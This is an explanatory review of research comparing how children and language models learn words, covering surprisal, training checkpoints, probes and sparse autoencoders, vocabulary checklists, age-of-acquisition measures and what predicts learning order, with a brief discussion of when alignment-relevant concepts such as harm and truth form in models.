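# How Language Models and Children Acquire Word Meanings, and What It Implies for Alignment-Relevant Concepts

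## What it means for a child or a language model to learn a word

Learning a word means connecting its spoken or written form with its meaning. Children usually say their first words around their first birthday, and literate adults know about 30,000 to 60,000 words. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also learn to use words appropriately, although they start as networks of random numbers and learn mostly from text. Psychologists have long tracked children's vocabularies with diaries, recordings and parents' checklists. More recently, researchers have begun to track models' word learning in a similar way, by examining copies of a model that developers saved during training.

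Psychologists can use language models to test how much a learner can pick up from the statistics of language alone. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, care more about when concepts such as harm, fairness and truth form in a model and whether anyone can find them there. What either group finds depends heavily on what counts as learning a word, and the usual measures for toddlers and language models have little in common.

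### Next-token prediction and surprisal

A language model processes text as tokens, the units that a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word may be split into several. Given some text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Trott's example from *How a model got its weights*, a good model gives "sugar" a high probability after "I like my coffee with cream and". Training consists of repeatedly making such predictions on real text and adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output) to make the actual next token a little more probable. Nobody gives the model definitions, and the actual next token is the only correction it gets.

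Surprisal measures how badly a single prediction went. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that occurred, or $-\log_2 p$ when the unit is bits. If the token is "sugar" and the model gave it a probability of 1/2, the surprisal is 1 bit. If the probability was 1/8, the surprisal is 3 bits. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a surprisal of about 15.6 bits for every token. The "loss" that developers watch fall during training is surprisal averaged over a large body of text.

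Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, tracked each word separately because an average over all words doesn't show what happens to any one of them. For each word, they took up to 512 occurrences in text that the model had not trained on and computed the average surprisal at about 200 points in training. They left out words that the tokenizer splits into pieces, which removed 40 of the 651 words on their list. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, instead multiply the probabilities of the pieces, so a word in two pieces with probabilities 1/2 and 1/4 gets a probability of 1/8.

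### Checkpoints and the models that come with them

A training step is one batch of predictions followed by one adjustment of the weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved after some step. Anyone who has the checkpoint from step 1,000 can run that partly trained model and test it in the same ways as the finished one.

For a long time, hardly anyone outside the large laboratories could do this. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) surveyed existing model families and counted the public checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the model with the fewest in each family. They found one for GPT-2, two for OPT, eight for BLOOM and thirty for GPT-Neo. Their own family, Pythia, has 154 for each of its 16 models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). Each training step uses 2,097,152 tokens, and a full run lasts 143,000 steps, or about 300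 billion tokens. The checkpoints include the untrained network, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every thousandth step after that.

Pythia also lets researchers tie a change between two checkpoints to the exact text used between them, because its models were trained on their text in the same order and the developers published tools for reconstructing each batch. Researchers can also rerun part of the training with different text. Biderman and Schoelkopf's team reran the last 7% and the last 21% of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, and gender bias fell on a benchmark chosen for the purpose.

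Other developers have also released checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI published training data and intermediate checkpoints for its Olmo 3 models, which were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The published checkpoints start rather late, so Shirin Abkenar and colleagues could not see in them the first rise in grammatical skill that they saw in Pythia. BabyLM, a yearly competition in training models on small amounts of text, requires entrants to provide checkpoints. Its call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), gives comparison with children's learning as one reason. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses all 154 checkpoints of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model to study how models come to separate the senses of an ambiguous word. The makers of the leading commercial models publish nothing comparable, so most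 of the public evidence on when concepts form comes from models of modest size.

### Reading a model's activations

Researchers calculate surprisal from a model's output. To study what happens inside the model, they record activations, the numbers that the network computes as text passes through it. The Pythia model with one billion parameters has 16 layers, and each layer produces a list of 2,048 numbers for every token. Weights stay fixed once training ends, but activations change with the input, so "lamb" gets different numbers in "friendly lamb" and "marinated lamb".

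A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a property can be read from those numbers. To test for truth, for example, a researcher runs statements labelled true or false through the model, records the activations at some layer, and fits a weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers that is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. If the sum also sorts statements that the researcher held back, the activations carry information that separates the two groups. The probe may be detecting something that only correlates with truth in those statements, such as how common their words are. Even if a probe shows that information about truth is present, the model may not use it when producing an answer.

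Probes find what the researcher went looking for. A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It is a small separate network that takes an activation list $x$, converts it into a much longer list $f$ in which nearly all entries are zero, and then rebuilds the original from the few that are not:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Here $W_e$, $W_d$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises using many entries at once. Each entry of $f$ corresponds to one direction in the model's activations, which researchers call a feature. They collect the passages where a feature is most active and try to name what the passages share, such as dogs or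 legal language. The name is a human interpretation of the examples. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that autoencoders with different random starting points can learn different features from the same model. To follow one feature through training, researchers fit a variant called a crosscoder to several checkpoints at once. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses 32 checkpoints.

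### How psychologists date a child's words

The standard instrument for measuring children's vocabulary is the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory (CDI), a checklist of some 400 to 700 words on which parents mark what their child "understands" or "understands and says". Parents of younger children report both, while parents of older children report only the words their child says. The instructions to parents in *MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories* (Marchman, Dale and Fenson, 2023) define these marks. A child understands "ball" if he or she turns and tries to find the ball on hearing "Get the ball". Having heard the word in a story is not enough. A child says a word if he or she produces it unprompted to name or describe something, even in the child's own pronunciation. Repeating the word after a parent doesn't count.

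The two columns differ a good deal because young children understand many more words than they say, partly because speech is hard to produce and partly because a partial grasp of a word is often enough to follow what is said. Parents also find it harder to tell whether a child understands a word than whether the child says it. Frank, Braginsky and colleagues (2016), in *Wordbank*, warn that reports of comprehension in younger children are probably biased in several ways, and that parents judge content words such as "ball" much better than function words such as "of". Researchers who want to date when children learn words therefore tend to use the "says" column.

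Parents can over- or underestimate what their child knows, and Frank and Braginsky's team do not treat a single tick as proof that a particular child knows a particular word. But the forms are easy to fill in, they cover present behaviour, and parents only have to recognise words on a list. Braginsky, Yurovsky and colleagues (2019) note in *Consistency and Variability in Children's Word Learning Across Languages* that the vocabulary totals agree well with direct observation and standardised tests, and that large samples give steady estimates for individual words even where any one child's record is noisy. The forms have been adapted, not simply translated, for more than 100 languages and dialects, according to a blog post for IASCL, the international association for the study of child language. Many completed forms end up in Wordbank, an open database that researchers anywhere can download.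 It passed 100,000 forms in early 2024, according to Wordbank's *New languages!* (2024).

To date a word, researchers take the share of children who say it in each one-month age group and fit a logistic curve, an S-shape that climbs from 0 to 1:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(t-m)}}$$

Here $t$ is age in months, $k$ is the steepness of the climb and $m$ is the age at which the curve crosses one half, which is the word's age of acquisition. For an invented word with $m = 20$ and $k = 0.5$, the curve predicts that 27% of children say it at 18 months, 50% at 20 months and 73% at 22 months. Age of acquisition describes a population, so some children will say the word at 15 months and others not until 25, and most will understand it before they say it. For a language model, the equivalent is the training step at which a chosen measure, often surprisal, crosses a threshold or settles.

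### How much language each learner gets

Children and language models learn from very different amounts of language. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives the figures for children, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) gives those for BERT and Chinchilla, two well-known older models.

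| Learner | Language input |
|---|---|
| Child, per month | 100,000 to 1 million words |
| Child, by age three | 30 to 40 million words at most |
| BERT | about 3.3 billion words |
| Pythia | about 300 billion tokens |
| Chinchilla | about 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Olmo 3 | up to 5.9 trillion tokens |

Other estimates for children are similar. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues put a child's input at about 10 million words a year, and Chang and Bergen, starting from 13,000 words a day, reach 19 million by the fourth birthday. Some rows count words and others count tokens, which are smaller. The 24 million words of child-directed speech on which Frank trained his own models came to about 47 million tokens, a factor of two. That difference is small compared with the gap between children and language models, which Frank's earlier article, *Bridging the data gap between children and large language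 models* (2023), put at four or five orders of magnitude.

Everything a talkative household says to a child in three years would fit into the first 20 to 40 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues find that Pythia models' preference for correct word forms first rises at or before 100 million tokens, which is about step 48. A child also gets much that the table leaves out, such as things to look at and people who answer back, so comparing word counts alone may understate how much input a child needs.

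### Three senses of knowing a word

People use "knowing a word" to mean at least three different abilities. One is predicting where the word occurs, which surprisal measures. A learner can partly succeed at this with very little. For example, a program that had only counted how often "sugar" follows "cream and" would do well on Trott's coffee sentence.

Learning a word can also mean being able to pick out what it refers to, as when a child hears "ball" and looks for the ball. Infants may manage some of this before they can point, which is why *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* describes eye tracking as a key method, since it records where a child looks on hearing a word. A model trained only on text has no objects to look for. Reference also doesn't apply to every word, since words like "of" don't name anything a person could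 point at.

The most demanding achievement is having the same concept as adults, which means applying the word to the right things and only those. A child can refer successfully without it. A child who calls every four-legged animal "dog" will be right whenever the animal is a dog, and a parent following the CDI instructions could fairly tick the word, because the parent has to judge only whether the child has a meaning for it, not whether that meaning is the adult one. Another child may know only that a gazelle is some kind of animal.

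Studies that compare a child's age of acquisition for "dog" with a model's usually compare when the child says the word, with some meaning attached, with when the model predicts it in text. Neither measure establishes when the learner had the concept of a dog.

### Alignment-relevant concepts

The difference between predicting a word and representing its concept may be a technicality for ordinary nouns, but it matters a great deal for alignment-relevant concepts, which are those whose representation affects whether a model behaves safely. The usual examples are harm, fairness, truth and deception. A model could predict the word "harm" very well in news reports and still fail to tell a harmful request from a harmless one when the word doesn't appear. Surprisal on the word is therefore poor evidence of whether the model has the concept that safety depends on.

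A concept is stable if its representation keeps its direction, its content and its effect on behaviour under further training. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues measured something close to stability of direction. They compared the internal representations of ordinary words at each checkpoint with those at the end of training, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide. In Pythia the similarity levelled off only after 100 billion tokens, whereas the models' knowledge of word forms had levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. The similarity has to reach 1 at the final checkpoint, so the informative result is how late it rises. The measurement doesn't show whether the words' effect on behaviour had also stopped changing.

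A concept is legible if an outside method can read it reliably from the activations, including on inputs unlike those the method was fitted to. For example, a truth probe fitted to statements about cities should also work on statements about chemistry. A concept can be legible without being stable, since a probe may read it well at one checkpoint and fail at a later one because the direction that represents it has moved.

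If developers knew when a concept such as harm forms, they could check it then and change the training data while it was still forming. Biderman and Khan's team want this kind of intervention instead of repairs to finished models. Developers would also know the earliest checkpoint from which a monitor built on that concept might keep working.

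## Which words come first, and how the moment of learning is measured

Children learning English usually say words such as "mommy", "ball", "dog" and "hi" first, and "if", "each" and "which" late. Language models learn words in almost the reverse order. The words that all four of Chang and Bergen's models learned earliest include "a", "and", "for", "the" and "was", while "kitty", "crayon", "popsicle" and "zebra" were among the last. "Yum" is among the first words for children and among the last for models.

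Lists like these depend on the rule for deciding when a model has learned a word. Researchers have tried several rules, and these can produce quite different orders for the same words in the same model.

### How Chang and Bergen date a word

Chang and Bergen trained four models on the same 852 million tokens of books and Wikipedia articles. Two predict each word using only the text before it. These are an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes one token at a time, and GPT-2, a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The other two, a bidirectional LSTM and BERT, predict a hidden word using the text on both sides of it. The models have between 37 and 109 million parameters, and each trained for a million steps. Chang and Bergen tested them on 611 words from the CDI.

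The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the word's average surprisal at each of 208 points in training. The points are 100 steps apart at the start, when a lot changes, and 10,000 steps apart at the end. The averages form a learning curve, which usually goes from high surprisal to low.
2. Fit a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to smooth out the bumps, with the logarithm of the training step on the horizontal axis.
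3. Find where the fitted curve crosses a cutoff. The step at that crossing is the word's age of acquisition in that model.

The cutoff lies halfway between the surprisal of a random guess and the lowest surprisal that the model ever reaches for the word:

$$\text{cutoff}(w) = \frac{S_{\text{chance}} + S_{\min}(w)}{2}$$

Chang and Bergen chose 50% by analogy with the 50% rule for children. The analogy is loose because the rule for children refers to half of a population, while theirs refers to half of a single learner's improvement.

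For the word "for", the LSTM's lowest surprisal is 4.4 bits, or a probability of about 1 in 21. A random guess from its vocabulary of 30,004 tokens has a surprisal of $\log_2 30{,}004 \approx 14.9$ bits. The cutoff is the midpoint, (14.9 + 4.4) / 2 = 9.65 bits, or a probability of about 1 in 800. If the fitted curve crossed that value at step 1,000 (an invented figure), the age of acquisition would be 3, because Chang and Bergen report the base-10 logarithm of the step.

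A model can reach the cutoff probability of 1 in 800 for a common word from the word's frequency alone. Roughly one English word in a hundred is "for", so a program that ignored context and always gave "for" a probability of 1 in 100 would have a surprisal of 6.6 bits, well under the cutoff. By this rule, the LSTM can acquire "for" before it has learned anything about where the word goes. For a word that makes up one token in a million, a program that used only frequency would have a surprisal of 19.9 bits, which is worse than a random guess. This happens with "lollipop", where the LSTM's surprisal gets worse than chance before it improves. Such rare words can cross the cutoff only once the model has begun to use context.

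Chang and Bergen considered a simpler rule that uses the midpoint of the fitted sigmoid instead of a cutoff, but it fails for words whose measured curve covers only part of an S. The sigmoid fitted to "for" starts at an implausible 156,753.5 bits and has its midpoint at $10^{-9.6}$ steps, effectively before training begins. They also tried cutoffs other than 50%, in increments of ten percentage points, and almost none of their conclusions about what makes models learn a word early or late changed direction.

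Another shortcut, using a finished model's surprisal for each word instead of checkpoints, is a poor way to measure when the model learned the word. The lowest surprisal correlates strongly with the age of acquisition, at 0.88 to 0.92, but mostly because both depend on how common the word is. After Chang and Bergen removed the effect of frequency, the correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.46.

### What makes a word early or late

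To find out what determines the order, Chang and Bergen ran regressions that predict each word's age of acquisition from five properties: its log frequency, the average length of the utterances it occurs in, its number of letters, its concreteness (rated by adults on a five-point scale) and its word class. They did the same for children, using ages from Wordbank and frequencies from CHILDES, a large collection of transcribed conversations with children. The table gives the direction of each effect with the other properties held constant.

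| Property | Language models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Earlier in all four | Earlier |
| In longer utterances | Later in three, no clear effect in the LSTM | Later |
| More letters | Earlier in all four | Later |
| More concrete | No clear effect | Earlier |
| Word class | LSTM and GPT-2: verbs and adjectives before nouns and function words; no clear effect in the other two | Nouns before verbs and adjectives, function words last |
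| Variation explained by all five | 92–95% | 43% |
| Variation explained by frequency alone | 91–94% | 1% |

In the models, frequency accounts for nearly all of the explained variation in when words are learned, and the other four properties together add about one percentage point. This is partly a result of the measure, since a very common word can cross the cutoff on frequency alone. A learning date measured this way for a word like "harm" or "fairness" would therefore mostly reflect how often the word occurs in the training text.

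Children and most of the models are slower to learn words that tend to occur in long utterances. This is the only clear similarity between them apart from the direction of the frequency effect. It may be surprising for the models, because a longer utterance gives them more context to predict from. Chang and Bergen take this as a sign that complicated sentences are hard to learn from even for a learner that has only text, so the same difficulty may partly explain the delay in children.

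Children tend to learn shorter words earlier, but language models tend to learn them later. Each test word reaches the models as a single token, which carries no information about its length, so the effect in models must come from something correlated with length. Chang and Bergen suggest ambiguity, since short words tend to have more meanings, which could make them harder to predict. For children, short words have the advantage of being easier to say.

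Chang and Bergen draw their strongest conclusion from concreteness and word class. If children learned "ball" before "which" because concrete nouns appear in easier verbal contexts, a model that learns only from verbal contexts should also learn concrete nouns early, but none of the four models did. Chang and Bergen infer that children's preference for concrete nouns comes from seeing and handling things, from other people, or from how children think. The argument is a good one, but the models' text was very unlike what children hear. Its sentences averaged 15.1 tokens, compared with 4.5 in CHILDES, and the log frequencies of the test words in the two collections correlated at only 0.78. Frequency also explains so much of the order in which the models learned words that a small effect of concreteness would be hard to detect. Children's early preference for nouns may not be universal either,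 since some studies have found that children learning Korean or Mandarin acquire verbs first.

### From word frequencies to longer contexts

The models' dependence on frequency is related to how their predictions develop. The simplest prediction uses a word's unigram probability, which is its overall frequency regardless of context. A bigram probability depends on the previous word, and an n-gram probability depends on the previous n − 1 words. For "I like my coffee with cream and", unigram prediction gives a high probability to "the" because it is common everywhere. Bigram prediction uses only "and", while trigram prediction uses "cream and", which is enough to make "sugar" likely.

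Chang and Bergen compared their models' predictions on 16,000 sequences with unigram and bigram predictions, using a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Early in training, all four models moved towards the unigram distribution and then away from it. They continued to approach the bigram distribution for a while before moving away from that too. Any good predictor will partly resemble word frequencies, because frequent words are likely, but this can't fully explain why the resemblance peaked early and then declined while the models kept improving. The two transformers were not built to favour the neighbouring word, so Chang and Bergen suspect that the progression from unigrams to bigrams comes from the prediction task itself.

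Later work provides much stronger evidence for this. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they correlated the probabilities the model gave to words with n-gram probabilities for n from 1 to 5. The correlation peaked first for unigrams, then for bigrams, and so on for longer n-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, most of all in the largest models. The test sentences did not occur in the training data, so the models could not have simply memorised them.

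Michaelov and colleagues also trained 18 models on the same text in the same order. Six were transformers, and the others used Mamba and RWKV, two designs that process text differently from transformers. From step 80 onwards, the models' word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between designs. Across all the models they studied, a word's frequency, its n-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the surrounding words accounted for up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities. Words therefore probably cross a surprisal threshold in much the same order in most language models trained on similar text. A newer design or a larger model is unlikely to make that order more like children's.

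### Frequency matters to children too

The 1% figure for children comes from a regression with frequency as the only predictor. It understates the role of frequency because the most frequent words in children's input are mostly words like "the" and "of", which children say late for other reasons. When Chang and Bergen held the other four properties constant, they found that children learn more frequent words earlier. In *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025) found that frequency alone explained 0.4% of the variation in children's ages of acquisition across 262 words, but leaving it out of the full set of five predictors lowered the explained share from 42% to 36%.

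Braginsky and colleagues found a similar pattern across ten languages, including Croatian, Turkish and Mexican Spanish. They analysed vocabulary checklists for over 32,000 children, each learning one of these languages. For about 400 words in each language, they used the child's age and nine properties of the word to predict whether the child understood or said it. They put all the properties on the same scale so that the coefficients could be compared. On average across languages, frequency was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.23, which means that the odds that a child knows a word are about 26% higher if the word is one standard deviation more frequent. Concreteness came next at 0.18, followed by how often the word occurs as an utterance on its own (0.17), as "no" and "thank you" often do.

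Every property had the same direction of effect in at least 17 of the 20 analyses (ten languages, with understanding and speaking analysed separately), except how pleasant or exciting adults find a word, which hardly mattered. Word length had a large effect on which words children say (−0.31) but a small one on which words they understand (−0.07). Long words therefore seem to be harder for children mainly because they are harder to pronounce, which is not a problem for language models.

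Which properties mattered most depended on the kind of word. For nouns, concreteness (0.44) mattered somewhat more than frequency (0.36), while for verbs and adjectives, frequency (0.41) mattered more than concreteness (0.28). For function words, being short and occurring in short utterances mattered most. Braginsky and colleagues had to take vocabulary data from one set of children and word frequencies from recordings of others, which probably makes the effect of frequency look weaker than it is. They also used English speakers' concreteness ratings for all ten languages.

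The effects of frequency and concreteness also depend on each other. Hearing "the" thousands of times does little for a child who can't work out what it means, and English-speaking toddlers rarely hear the word "yurt", even though a yurt is easy to picture. Coffey, Zeitlin and colleagues (2024), in *It's All in the Interaction*, tested this idea on 1,461 American children aged 16 to 30 months and 671 words. Instead of concreteness, they used adult ratings of imageability, meaning how easily a word brings a picture to mind. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.99, so they measure practically the same thing.

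More frequent words in the sample tended to be less imageable (a correlation of −0.52), which is why frequency looks so weak on its own. Function words were the most frequent class and the least imageable, and on average only 25% of children said a given function word, compared with 46% for a given noun. When the model included both properties, each had a large effect, and the effect of frequency was larger for more imageable words. The coefficients imply that making a word one standard deviation more frequent multiplies the odds that a child says it by about 3.6 if the word is easy to picture (one standard deviation above average) and by about 1.7 if it is hard to picture (one below).

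This interaction became slightly but reliably weaker as children got older, as one would expect if they learn to use words they already know to work out new, more abstract ones. Coffey and colleagues also found that word class still made a difference after they accounted for frequency, imageability and the interaction. Social words such as "hi" were the easiest, followed by nouns, then verbs and adjectives, then function words.

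Children may learn imageable words earlier because they don't yet have the concepts behind abstract words, or because they have those concepts but can't tell from the situation which one the speaker means. Coffey and colleagues favour the second explanation because of children adopted from abroad who start learning English between the ages of two and a half and five. These children presumably have the same concepts as other preschoolers, yet their early English vocabularies look much like those of infants. If this is right, children learn "ball" early because they can easily see what the speaker is talking about, which a model that has only text cannot do.

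The interaction is less well established than the separate effects of frequency and imageability. In earlier studies, Hansen looked for it in Norwegian and Smolík looked for it in Czech, and neither found it. Coffey and colleagues point out that both studies left out function words and social words, and predicted one age per word instead of what each child says. Either choice could hide an interaction. But if leaving out function words is enough to make it disappear, then the interaction mostly helps explain why children are slow to learn "the" and "of", and less why they learn "dog" before "zebra". Settling this would require running both kinds of analysis on the same languages, which nobody has done yet.

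Word frequency affects word learning differently in children and models. Repetition helps a child most when the child can tell what the word refers to, whereas a model learns from every occurrence in its training text, whatever the word means.

### Knowing where a word does not belong

All the dates for models so far come from passages in which the word occurs, so they don't show which words a model overuses. A model that gave "dog" a probability of one half after every possible context would have a surprisal of 1 bit for the word, far lower than any real model achieves, and by Chang and Bergen's measure it would count as having learned the word very well. But it would give "dog" the same probability after "she opened the" and "on the other". A model can't do this with all words at once, since its probabilities have to add up to 1.

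Ficarra and colleagues therefore also measured surprisal in contexts where some other word comes next. Surprisal should go up there as the model learns. They defined nine measures in all, by combining three sets of contexts with three ways of scoring. The contexts are those where the word occurs, those where it doesn't, and both together. The simplest way of scoring is to average the surprisal over contexts from real text. Another is to weight the contexts by the model's own probabilities, so that the measure reflects what the model itself treats as a likely place for the word. The last is to compare the model with a much stronger one, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For contexts $c_1, \dots, c_M$ this is

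$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left|\log\frac{q(w \mid c_m)}{r(w \mid c_m)}\right|$$

where $q$ is the probability from the model under study and $r$ is the probability from the stronger one. The advantage of this comparison is that many words may be acceptable in a context to different degrees, while the text only shows which one the writer happened to choose.

Several of the measures rise and fall during training, so a halfway cutoff makes no sense for them. Ficarra and colleagues instead date a word to the point after which its measure stops moving:

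$$\mathrm{AoA}(w) = \min\{\,t : |\sigma(w,s) - \sigma(w,s')| < \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } s, s' \ge t\,\}$$

Here $\sigma(w,s)$ is the value of the measure for word $w$ at step $s$, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, which they set at 0.07. Suppose the values at six successive checkpoints are 9.00, 6.00, 4.10, 4.05, 4.08 and 4.06. From the third checkpoint onwards, the values differ by at most 0.05, so the model has learned the word at that checkpoint.

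This rule can be applied more widely than a cutoff, but it detects only that learning has stopped, regardless of what the model has learned by then. A word whose surprisal never improved would count as learned at the first checkpoint. The training updates also shrank steadily over each run, which may make measures settle late in training for reasons unrelated to the word. Of the 262 words in the main analysis, 65 never settled on one of the measures that weight contexts by the model's own probabilities.

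They applied the nine measures to GPT-2 models trained on three bodies of text: 29 million tokens of child-directed speech from CHILDES, the 100-million-word BabyLM collection, and about 600 million words of books, Wikipedia and film subtitles. The measures mostly gave different orders of word learning. For the largest body of text, the table shows how much of the variation in each order the five word properties explain.

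| Way of scoring | Where the word occurs | Where it doesn't | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over real text | 62% | 8% | 55% |
| Weighted by the model's own probabilities | 46% | 26% | 6% |
| Difference from the stronger model | 58% | 3% | 30% |

Chang and Bergen's measure is in the top left corner. A word's frequency and the other properties predict fairly well when a model learns where the word belongs, but they predict almost nothing about when it learns where the word doesn't belong. Ficarra and colleagues looked closely at eight words, from "the" to "puzzle", and in the plain average over unsuitable contexts, all eight settled late and at about the same time. Such a measure therefore gives little order of learning to compare with children's.

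None of the nine orders resembled the order in which children learn words. Across all three bodies of text, no correlation with children's ages of acquisition was stronger than 0.31 in either direction, so even the best measure accounted for no more than about a tenth of the variation. On some measures, the models trained on the BabyLM collection came closest. Training on CHILDES, which consists of speech to children, didn't make the order more childlike, but CHILDES was also by far the smallest of the three, so this comparison can't separate the effects of its size from those of its content.

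Surprisal in context can also make a model look as if it knows words that it can't recognise on their own. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025), in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, tested models on pairs of real and invented words, such as "sending" and "monding". For frequent words, a Pythia model with 14 million parameters gave the real word the higher probability 90.5% of the time when a real sentence led up to it, but 66.6% of the time when only a space came before it (chance is 50%). A one-billion-parameter Pythia did better on both tests, but still scored higher with context than without (97.7% against 87.5%).

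Models that read single letters instead of longer tokens did not have this problem. One with only half a million parameters got 97.6% right without any context. The test may underestimate token-based models, because a lone word after a space may be an odd input for them. But when Bunzeck and Zarrieß put the pairs into unrelated sentences, the billion-parameter Pythia still picked the real word only 76.6% of the time. The letter-based models also learned to recognise words before they learned grammar, as children do, while the token-based models learned both at once. Whether a model learns words before grammar therefore depends partly on the tokenizer, which its developers choose before training.

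### Why the two studies disagree about concreteness

Chang and Bergen found that concreteness makes no difference to when a model learns a word. Ficarra and colleagues report that their models learned concrete words later than abstract ones, the opposite of children. They also report that concreteness explained 30% of the variation on the measure closest to Chang and Bergen's. Both results can be true because the two studies addressed different questions.

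The 30% comes from a regression with concreteness as the only predictor. Concrete words are rarer than abstract ones in written text. In Chang and Bergen's training data, log frequency and concreteness correlated at −0.64. A model that learned words purely in order of frequency would therefore learn concrete words late, even if concreteness itself had no effect. Chang and Bergen found that concreteness doesn't matter among words of equal frequency. The figures from Ficarra and colleagues agree. Frequency alone explained 61.4% of the variation on that measure, and all five properties together explained 61.6%, so concreteness can have added almost nothing. Their claim that models appear to struggle with concrete words goes further than their regressions support.

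Word length shows a similar pattern. On most of the nine measures, the models learned longer words, which are also rarer, later than shorter ones. Chang and Bergen's models learned longer words earlier once frequency was held constant.

In children, by contrast, the effect of concreteness doesn't depend on frequency. Concreteness alone explains 26% of the variation in their ages of acquisition, and its effect remains strong when frequency is in the regression. Models learn concrete words late because those words are rare, but children learn them early anyway.

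### Why final surprisal helps when learning order doesn't

Other research seems to contradict the finding that models are of little use for predicting when children learn words. Portelance, Degen and Frank (2020), in *Predicting Age of Acquisition in Early Word Learning Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained an LSTM on 6.5 million words of speech to children. They used each word's average surprisal at the end of training to predict the age at which children first say the word. To test the predictions, they predicted the age for each of their 314 words using a regression fitted to the other 313.

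Predicting that every word is learned at the average age gave an error of 2.35 months. Surprisal alone reduced this to 2.12 months, and frequency alone to 2.00. Combining frequency with properties such as concreteness and length brought it to 1.92, and adding surprisal reduced it to 1.88. This last improvement is only about a day, but it was uneven across word types. The error fell by 0.22 months for function words and by 0.08 for verbs and adjectives, and it rose slightly for nouns. The 50 words whose predictions improved most included half of all the function words and only one of the 189 nouns.

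Portelance and colleagues attribute this to how children work out what words mean. To understand "give" or "with", a child needs the other words in the sentence, so it helps if those words are regular. The nouns in the study were almost all concrete (their average concreteness rating was 4.86 out of 5), and a child can often learn such words from pointing or a parent's gaze. A 2023 follow-up, *Predicting Age of Acquisition for Children's Early Vocabulary in Five Languages*, found the same split between nouns and other words in all five languages. It also compared words with the same meaning across languages and found that children produced a verb or adjective earlier in languages where it was more predictable from its context. This is stronger evidence than a correlation within one language, because the meaning stays roughly the same while the predictability changes.

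These results don't conflict with those of Ficarra and colleagues, because final surprisal and learning order are different quantities. A trained model's surprisal for a word mainly reflects how well the surrounding words predict it in the language the model trained on. Children hear the same language, so the same regularities can help them. The model is only used to measure those regularities, so it doesn't matter whether it learned in a childlike way. Learning order, however, depends on how the learner learns. In a model it mostly reflects word frequency and the shift from unigrams to longer contexts, and there's no reason a child should go through the same stages. Children also seem to get faster at learning words as they gain experience, which Frank finds that language models do not. Final surprisal and learning order are only weakly related once frequency is removed from both, so final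 surprisal can be informative about children even if learning order isn't.

If surprisal measures the language more than the learner, quite different models should predict children's ages of acquisition about equally well, and those predictions would be a weak test of how humanlike a model is. Models did perform about equally well in the BabyLM competition. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports average errors between 2.05 and 2.07 months for the entries that attempted the task, and 2.04 for the best baseline model.

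The studies differ in more than their choice of predictor. Portelance and colleagues checked whether surprisal improves a prediction that already includes frequency, while Ficarra and colleagues directly correlated the ages at which models and children learn words. The models' learning order could improve such a prediction even if the direct correlation is weak. Feng and Frank (2026) tested this with small GPT-2 models in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*. They started with a regression that uses frequency, concreteness and word class to predict when children learn each word, then added the order in which the models learned the words.

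Adding learning order did not improve the prediction of children's ages. The test used AIC, a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra predictor. Only a drop of more than 2 would count as an improvement, a threshold set beforehand, and the score rose by 0.66. With the other properties held constant, the remaining correlation between learning order and children's ages was −0.085. Learning order does slightly better in models that get pictures along with words. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) trained one such model on recordings from children's own surroundings and found that word difficulty for the model was modestly related to word difficulty for children.

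## What changes when models learn from what children see and hear

Most of the models in the comparisons so far learned from books and web pages. They had far more language than a child gets but nothing to see, hear or interact with, so the comparison may be unfair. If a model learns "the" before "ball", the cause may be its input and not the way it learns. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) lists much the same differences between models and children, and leaves open whether models could learn grammar as efficiently as children from the same input.

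Researchers can test this by changing the input. Some have trained models on transcripts of what particular children heard, and others on video from cameras that children wore on their heads.

### Whether a model can stand in for a child

Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, argue for using models as proxies for children. Researchers can repeatedly withhold part of a model's language input to see what happens, which they may not do to a child.

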